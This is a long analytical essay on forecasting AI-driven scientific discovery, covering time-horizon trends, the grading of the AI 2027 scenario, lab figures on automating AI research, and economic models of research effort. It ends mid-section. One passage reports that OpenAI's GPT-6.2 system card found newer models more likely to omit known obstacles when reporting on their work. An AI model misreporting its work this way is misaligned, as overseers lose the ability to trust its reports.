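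A third problem is the limited range of the tests. The longest task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person about 30 hours, while the usual forecasting target, a month of work, is 167 hours. A forecast of month-long tasks therefore extrapolates to tasks more than five times as long as any METR used to build the scale. Other benchmarks have a maximum score, which forecasts can exceed. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, has a theoretical maximum score of about 1.82. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some people in a forecasting survey predicted scores above that.

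The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured trend. In Zhu's contamination test, removing a few suspect benchmarks slowed the trend but hardly changed how the models ranked. A forecaster who checked only whether the benchmarks agreed on the ranking would have missed the problem.

Finally, trend lines usually follow only the best models, which researchers identify after seeing the results. In the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the price decline was almost twice as large when they kept only the models that offered good value at release. That selection is reasonable for estimating what the best available model costs, since a discovery needs only one model, but forecasters are wrong to apply the result to AI models in general.

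Choosing the models with the best scores also favors those that scored well by luck. GPT-5's time horizon has a 95% interval of 2 to 8 hours, or a standard error of about a factor of 1.4. If five equally capable models each had an independent error of this size, the longest measured horizon would be about 50% too long on average. With twenty models, it would be about 90% too long. If the number of competing models rose from five to twenty, the trend would therefore overstate growth by about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at a four-month doubling time. The real effect should be smaller, because all the models take the same tests and share much of the error. This luck is a minor problem for the time-horizon trend compared with the choice of start date.

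### How long a task discovery requires

All these errors concern the trend. A forecast date also depends on the target, which for discovery is much less certain than the trend. If a discovery requires tasks ten times as long as a forecaster assumed, AI needs log2(10), or 3.3, more doublings. That adds about 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 23 months at seven months.

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, and compares three targets:

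| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, one month of work | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 1,670 hours, ten months | 5.4 | June 2028 | October 2029 |
| 16,700 hours, over eight years | 8.7 | July 2029 | October 2031 |

Using the slower doubling time delays the forecast date for the one-month target by six months. Making the target ten times as long delays it by 13 months even at the faster rate, so uncertainty about the target matters more here than uncertainty about the rate.

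For distant targets, however, changing the rate moves the date more than a tenfold change in the target does, because an error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling. With these two rates, this happens for targets more than about 4.4 doublings away, or beyond roughly 860 hours.

A factor of ten is a reasonable assumption, since METR found a 5x to 18x gap between outside contractors and the code's maintainers. If that gap also holds in research, the target shifts by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings depending on whether a "month of work" means a newcomer's month or an expert's. At four months per doubling, this moves the forecast by 9 to 17 months. That range excludes uncertainty about how many months of work a discovery takes.

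Forecasts of general AI have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because automating labor also requires companies to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The phrase "more significant discoveries" has no agreed definition, so people who use it may be forecasting different things.

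### How AI 2027 has fared

Few forecasts of advanced AI are old enough to check, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. The most thorough grading so far is of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It scores each measurable prediction by pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65 and considers most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

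The overall number depends on the averaging method. Averaged individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power. The graders didn't want those seven to dominate, so they averaged by category instead, which lowered the result to between 0.58 and 0.66. They were grading their own work, and choosing the less flattering average is to their credit, though an outside grader would still be preferable.

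The individual results differ widely:

- *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than in the scenario.
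- The 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

The time-horizon result is the most relevant to the forecasts discussed here. Progress appears a third slower than the published curve predicted, but on schedule if one reruns the model.

*AI 2027* also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and did poorly there. After publication, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The graders therefore lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was close to what they had assumed for the start. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that its starting estimate had been too high, so the poor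 grade reflects that mistake as well as slow progress since.

The scenario's takeoff year begins about 21 months after its publication in April 2025 and ends about 33 months after. Dividing those intervals by the overall pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gets the same dates, then delays them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

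Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to the scenario. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading writes that revenue has since moved further ahead of the prediction. The group's own timelines got longer during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says they have become slightly shorter. The update concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original model, the amount of effective compute such a system needs was set using time horizons, so even this more elaborate forecast relied on a judgment about which horizon is long enough.

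*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It judges three to be on track and one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade, even though the essay's headline date was only a year away when the scorecard came out.

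### Forecasts that were too slow

The survey that Epoch AI analyzed asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress in AI. The starting values include o3's results where Epoch AI gives them.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
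| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were too optimistic about only one measure in the table, SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of an S-curve, so they predicted a score close to the likely ceiling of about 90%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because many relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend.

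Many of the survey's respondents assumed that revenue would grow 2x to 3x a year, but it grew about 4.8x. The survey's starting figure was also out of date. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, although even from there, the growth they assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

An older forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake over a longer period. In the online discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quotes a retrospective on her model, which estimates when there will be enough computing power for advanced AI. Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the value of a given amount of computing by about 4, and the second by about 240.

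According to the retrospective, Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of how much the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, had fallen. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the big savings. Improvement was much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Similarly, Emberson and Roodman later found that costs fall fastest for scores that models have only recently reached. A forecaster who accurately measures progress on an old, easy benchmark can therefore still be far too pessimistic about the frontier.

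## What AI laboratories measure in their own research

When OpenAI published its discovery forecast in November 2025, it cited its own research progress, which outsiders could not check. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures cover research on AI itself, so they support a forecast about biology or physics only indirectly, but they are the closest outsiders can get to the evidence behind OpenAI's forecast.

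### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. The paper defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and doesn't limit how much direction a person may give, so a system that completed one in five three-day tasks, with frequent corrections, could arguably qualify.

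OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has kept the date but described the goal less ambitiously over time. In October 2025 the goal was a fully automated researcher. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The September post describes a system that works under human supervision.

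Most of the post's figures measure activity. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. An engineer paid $120 an hour, the wage on METR's cost chart, earns $960 in an eight-hour day. At that wage, the median researcher's agents cost less than one extra engineer, and agents for the top 10% of users cost as much as at least seven.

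Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in under three months. However, the ratio measures running time rather than output, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much as one that finishes its task in the same time. The number of experiments per experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had grown a lot since 2025.

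A decline in requests for help at OpenAI may be better evidence that agents are useful. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels than they used to, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Researchers are probably asking colleagues less because they are getting help elsewhere. However, this help is with infrastructure, which is very different from coming up with new ideas.

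OpenAI also classified its agents' output tokens by type of work, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision stated in one sentence may take thousands of lines of code to carry out. However, OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

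### How OpenAI counts a success

To find out whether the agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The results exclude tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not establish and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

This method probably overstates the agents' abilities. Whether a bug is fixed is easy to check, but whether an idea was worth a month of work is much harder to judge, so tasks that involve choosing ideas are more likely to be missing from the data.

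OpenAI found that success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If 60% of all such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% succeeded without help. On METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unaided 50% horizon of 12 hours in February. Real research tasks may be harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, or researchers may step in before they need to. The published figure can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts a single hint the same as a complete rescue.

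Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, reads OpenAI's data less favorably, as showing flat performance on real research tasks during 2026. Both readings could fit a chart with several difficulty groups if success rates rose in some groups but not in others. The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As they trust the agents more, they may hand over harder work, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents improve. They may also learn which tasks to avoid delegating, which would push the rate up. Running each new model on the same set of real research tasks would remove this problem.

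Naam also estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he may be doing the same.

OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in its metrics, because the tasks that AI does worst will take up a larger share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power may also become a bottleneck.

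The post also gives some idea of how much a safety pause might delay the 2028 goal. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work covered by the post dropped 59%. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore delay research by much less than their length suggests.

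### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published a different kind of measurement on 17 September. Its R&D Automation Index rates how much of each research task its model Claude does, on a scale from AL0 to AL5 that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the results for August:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None |
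| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

In February, the share that Claude led was below 1%. "Leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role at AL4, since a person still decides the task and supervises the work.

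凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organized them into a tree of 542 tasks, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

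So Claude researched and graded its own contribution. A constant bias would make every month's figure too high or too low, but the figures would still rise. The February figure is more doubtful if Anthropic got it by applying July's list of tasks to earlier work, because the older records may contain less detail about how people used AI.

The index can also jump when AI improves only a little. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest gain would have let them all reach it at about the same time. The rise from under 1% to 26% shows that Anthropic's staff work differently, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable.

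People are already extrapolating from it. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could bring it close to full automation by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches 90% about ten months sooner, around the beginning of 2027. Neither curve gives a date for AL5, because 90% at AL4 would still mean people were supervising nearly all of the work.

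### Whether AI has doubled the pace

How much of the work AI does matters less for forecasts than how much faster the models improve as a result. Anthropic has set itself a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August risk report said it did not believe its models had reached that line. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

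In May, METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt Anthropic's assessments of this kind. It reviewed the section on AI research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Besides reporting the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index, METR judged that, overall, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in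 training compute did not cause it.

On the public figures, the odds that Anthropic has crossed its line are close to even. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8x, slightly below the line. Applying the same 80% to overall increases to 1.3x and 3x gives about 1.2x and 2.6x. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the line already.

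Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating in informal Slack polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were right, the employees could be finishing their work only about twice as fast overall. This would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged.

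This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process you can't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Anthropic had already reached such a limit by June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

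Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts to METR's published evidence in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the omitted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

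Self-reported figures can be wrong in either direction. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was that month, might exaggerate its progress, but it might also understate it in a document about risk, where a slower pace looks better. METR complained that the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

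OpenAI's latest update, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is the safety report it published with its new models on 17 November. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a first for a model OpenAI has released. This rating is a classification and does not measure pace. OpenAI also reports there that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a warning for anyone who uses AI to measure AI's work (noted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

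Google's executives have made similar claims without publishing comparable figures. According to the personal blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist, Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases.

### What happened when outsiders set the question

The laboratories' figures mostly describe AI working alongside expert staff. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested what agents can do alone. They gave an agent the central question, but not the text, of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Both papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

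R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and web access. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results with no human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized weak experimental design, unsupported conclusions and writing so dense that it hid what the agents had done. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the result on another company's model, had a similar outcome.

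Neither agent spent half its budget, so lack of money was not the problem. The agents did not lack criticism either, since their automated reviewing tools raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. On one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, but the agent kept pursuing unpromising directions and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

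Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral, because they had already answered the question their own way and at least one, David Africa, co-wrote the study. Newer models might also do better. But the agents did well on engineering and badly on judgment, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning and with the poor results on METR's tasks that call for judgment.

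Owen and Bye of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion on 9 October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### From AI research to other sciences

AI agents are unusually well suited to AI research. Most experiments run on a computer, many produce a score within hours or days, and the people who build the agents know the work well enough to train them for it. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and an agent can't shorten that wait by writing code faster. The same speed-up in coding and analysis would therefore help less in most laboratory sciences.

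Poor judgment also wastes more outside machine learning. An agent that chooses a bad hypothesis in machine learning wastes some computing time, but in chemistry it may waste scarce material and a month of a technician's time. For research that depends on choosing the right experiment, the AI laboratories' results so far are probably close to the best one could expect in other fields.

Mathematics is an exception because it needs no laboratory. Some small discoveries in other fields may also be easier than a NeurIPS paper if they need only a known method and data that nobody has examined.

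Faster AI research could still bring discoveries forward in every field by producing better models sooner. OpenAI made its forecast in November 2025, about 26 months before the start of 2028. If it had assumed the old pace of progress, and that pace then doubled, the same progress would take 13 months and end in December 2026. But OpenAI already planned to automate its research when it chose the date, so it probably counted on some of this speed-up. Forecasts that extend METR's recent time horizons also include some of it, because AI already helped build the newest models. Doubling the pace again would count the same help twice.

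## How cheaper research work turns into discoveries

A laboratory that can afford ten times as much AI research work will make fewer than ten times as many discoveries, because some of the extra work will repeat what someone else is already doing and the easiest problems will run out sooner. Economists who study long-run growth have modeled both effects, and their models give a rough estimate of how many more discoveries cheaper research would produce.

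### The idea production function

An idea production function relates the pace of discovery to how much research people do and how much they already know. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new knowledge per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and A is the existing stock of knowledge. In AI research, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability.

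The exponent λ shows how much of any extra research effort is useful. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because many of them do the same work.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage falls each year, so keeping growth steady requires more and more researchers.

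Bloom and three colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that knowledge doesn't build on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more researchers.

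### A tenfold fall in price

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given AI capability falls 13-fold a year, or tenfold in about 11 months. If AI can do all of a field's research work and the field's budget stays the same, a single tenfold price drop raises research effort tenfold and the pace of discovery by a factor of 10^λ.

The gain shrinks afterwards, because the faster pace uses up the easier ideas. The formula implies that A^β rises each year in proportion to L^λ, which makes the slowdown easy to calculate. If the field was progressing steadily, with research effort growing 4% a year before and after the jump, the time t that it needs for T years of ordinary progress satisfies:

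10^λ × (1.04^(λt) − 1) = 1.04^(λT) − 1

β drops out of this equation because the field's earlier pace already reflects it. The 4% is an assumption, as are the three values of λ in the table.

| λ | Immediate speed-up from 10x effort | Time to make 50 years of progress | Effort needed to make it in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 12 years | 13x |
| 0.75 | 5.6x | 16 years | 21x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 22 years | 59x |

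In the long run, the field ends up about 59 years ahead of where it would have been, whatever the value of λ, because effort growing 4% a year would have taken 59 years to increase tenfold. A single fall in price therefore brings progress forward but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

But the price of AI work has been falling every year. If it fell tenfold annually and budgets stayed the same, knowledge in this model would eventually grow about 60 times as fast as before. That is hard to believe, and it results from assuming that a field can always use more researchers and that research consists only of work AI can do.

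### How many researchers a field can use

Optimists such as the economist Noah Smith argue that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers. A human scientist takes decades to train, while copying a trained model takes very little time. Every copy is also as good as the original, whereas a country that keeps hiring scientists eventually has to hire less able ones.

The number of AI agents could be very large. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the computing hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips could be made, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

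With today's most capable models, roughly 33 million to 167 million agents would run day and night. Each would work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so together they would supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the central estimate is 1.9 billion agents, supplying the hours of 8 billion workers. Epoch AI earlier estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone, a tiny number compared with the world's workforce.

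These figures measure hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Most of the hardware will also serve paying customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this point about cloud companies' data centers, which are likely to use little of their capacity to run experiments for AI researchers. But 1% of the low estimate would still equal the working hours of 1.4 million full-time researchers.

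A field may not be able to use all the added researchers. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical paper adds almost nothing, unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods. The standard formula still assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

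Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that useful research effort equals either the effort available or the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. Software that organizes teams of agents raises the second amount, but developing such software takes research.

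Unlike human researchers, new AI agents can start with everything the previous ones learned, and they can share code and results without years of education. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to explosive progress, but argues that past growth rates can't show when.

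### What large teams of agents have achieved

Some evidence suggests that λ for AI agents is lower than optimistic forecasts assume. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in forecasts of runaway AI progress. One such forecast, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which means a λ of about 1.4. Naam finds that in the clearest experiments on larger teams, multiplying the number of agents by the same factor again adds at best the same gain on hard problems as before, and often a smaller one.

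The value of λ makes a big difference for large teams. Doubling the output takes four times as many agents if λ is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. If output instead rises by a constant amount each time the number of agents is multiplied by a given factor, it eventually grows more slowly than in any of these cases.

A possible counterexample comes from OpenAI, which says it solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with around 10,000 agents in an 88-hour run. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. But only a comparison with smaller teams on the same problem could show whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well.

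Naam accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. Ten thousand agents working on one famous conjecture will often try the same approach, but they need not repeat each other's work if each takes a different neglected question. Lower prices should therefore increase the number of small discoveries more reliably than they bring forward a particular major one.

Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, replies in an introduction that he isn't sure how much diminishing returns to teams matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. This is fair, since a better model may find an approach that no number of copies of the old one would have tried. It also means that Smith's forecast depends more on capability than on the number of agents.

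### The weeks that AI can't remove

A research project might take 100 weeks, with 60 spent on thinking and coding and 40 on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding s times as fast, the project takes 60/s + 40 weeks. That is 70 weeks when s is 2 and 46 weeks when s is 10. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take 40 weeks, so the greatest possible speed-up is 2.5x.

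The economists Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones use the term "weak links" for tasks that cannot replace one another, so that the slowest limits the whole. A standard formula covers this case and milder ones:

speed of research = (0.6 × s^ρ + 0.4 × e^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here e is the speed of experiments, and both speeds are 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. At ρ = −1, the formula describes the 100-week project exactly. For any ρ below zero, faster thinking alone can't raise the speed of research above 0.4^(1/ρ).

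| ρ | Thinking and coding 10x as fast | Thinking and coding infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0x | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 3.5x | 98x |
| −0.5 | 2.9x | 6.3x |
| −1 | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| −2 | 1.6x | 1.6x |

(At ρ = 0 the formula becomes s^0.6 × e^0.4.)

A tenfold gain speeds up research between 1.6x and 4x in every row, so someone forecasting the effect of the next fall in price can manage without an exact value of ρ. Forecasts about unlimited AI labor depend on it almost entirely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of AI research at ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace about 30x. (The table gives 98x because thinking has a weight of 60% there. With equal weights the ceiling is 32x.)

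Nobody has a good measurement of ρ. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labor can replace the computing used for experiments in AI research, but got inconclusive results.

The 100-week example is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that AI doesn't reduce the number of experiments. If better planning made half of them unnecessary, the wait would fall to 20 weeks and the greatest possible speed-up would double to 5x. Many experiments can often be avoided. The Decoder reports that two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. But avoiding such ideas takes judgment, the skill on which agents have done worst in tests of open-ended research.

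### A century of biology in a decade

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once there is AI that amounts to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Naam stresses that Amodei imagines each of these geniuses as more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, so the forecast assumes much more than a large number of today's agents.

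The forecast ranges from 50 years of progress in 10 years, a 5x speed-up, to 100 years of progress in 5, a 20x speed-up. In the idea production function with a λ of 0.5, a 5x speed-up requires 59 times the research effort, and a 20x speed-up requires about 3,500 times. Falling prices and growing computing capacity could plausibly supply 59 times the effort, and perhaps 3,500 times.

Experiments are a much tighter constraint. To complete the 100-week project 5 times as fast, AI would have to remove all the thinking time and cut the wait for experiments from 40 weeks to 20. To complete it 20 times as fast, AI would have to cut the wait to 5 weeks. Biologists can run some experiments in parallel or replace them with simulations, but cells and animals still take time to grow.

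Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data, laws, human institutions and the complexity of living systems among the limits on what intelligence can do, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. His forecast of 5 to 10 years already allows for some delay. It therefore depends on whether AI can invent faster ways to experiment, which today's price and capability trends don't measure.

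The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more scientific output may not mean more progress. OpenAI's figures on its own research illustrate how activity can grow much faster than useful work. According to Naam, token use per researcher at the company grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.

Even 1.6 times as many experiments would be a substantial gain if they were equally good. METR also judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the rate of improvement is a measure of results. But AI researchers can quickly discard a bad idea when a benchmark score drops. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry is harder to dismiss in a field where reviewers have to judge each paper by reading it, because ten times as many papers could make the good ones hard to find.

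### Why cheap checking matters

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review by Zitnik and colleagues (2026), distinguishes mathematics from biomedicine by the cost of checking results. In mathematics and in searches for better computer programs, a computer can often verify a candidate solution as soon as a model produces it, at almost no cost. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may answer only part of the question.

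The expected cost of one success is:

(cost of a candidate + cost of checking it) / chance that a candidate is right

Suppose a candidate costs $10 to generate and one in 1,000 is right. The checking costs below are invented to illustrate how differently the two fields respond.

| | Mathematics | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one candidate | $0.01 | $5,000 |
| Cost of one success | $10,010 | $5,010,000 |
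| Same, with candidates 10x cheaper | $1,010 | $5,001,000 |
| Same, with $10 candidates and one in 100 right | $1,001 | $501,000 |

Making candidates ten times cheaper to generate cuts the cost per success almost tenfold in mathematics but only 0.2% in biology. Making the model's guesses ten times as likely to succeed cuts it tenfold in both fields. The capability trend therefore matters more to a biologist than the price trend, especially whether models get better at choosing what to test.

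Zitnik and colleagues note that several AI systems have already produced findings that laboratories confirmed, which is the main reply to the argument that AI has little to offer biology because of the cost of checking. They think AI systems still lack a continuous loop in which they revise their hypotheses as results arrive over days or months and learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving. A model could produce thousands of correct theorems without making even a small discovery if none of them interested specialists.

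### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Better AI could speed up AI research enough to produce better AI still sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

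return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

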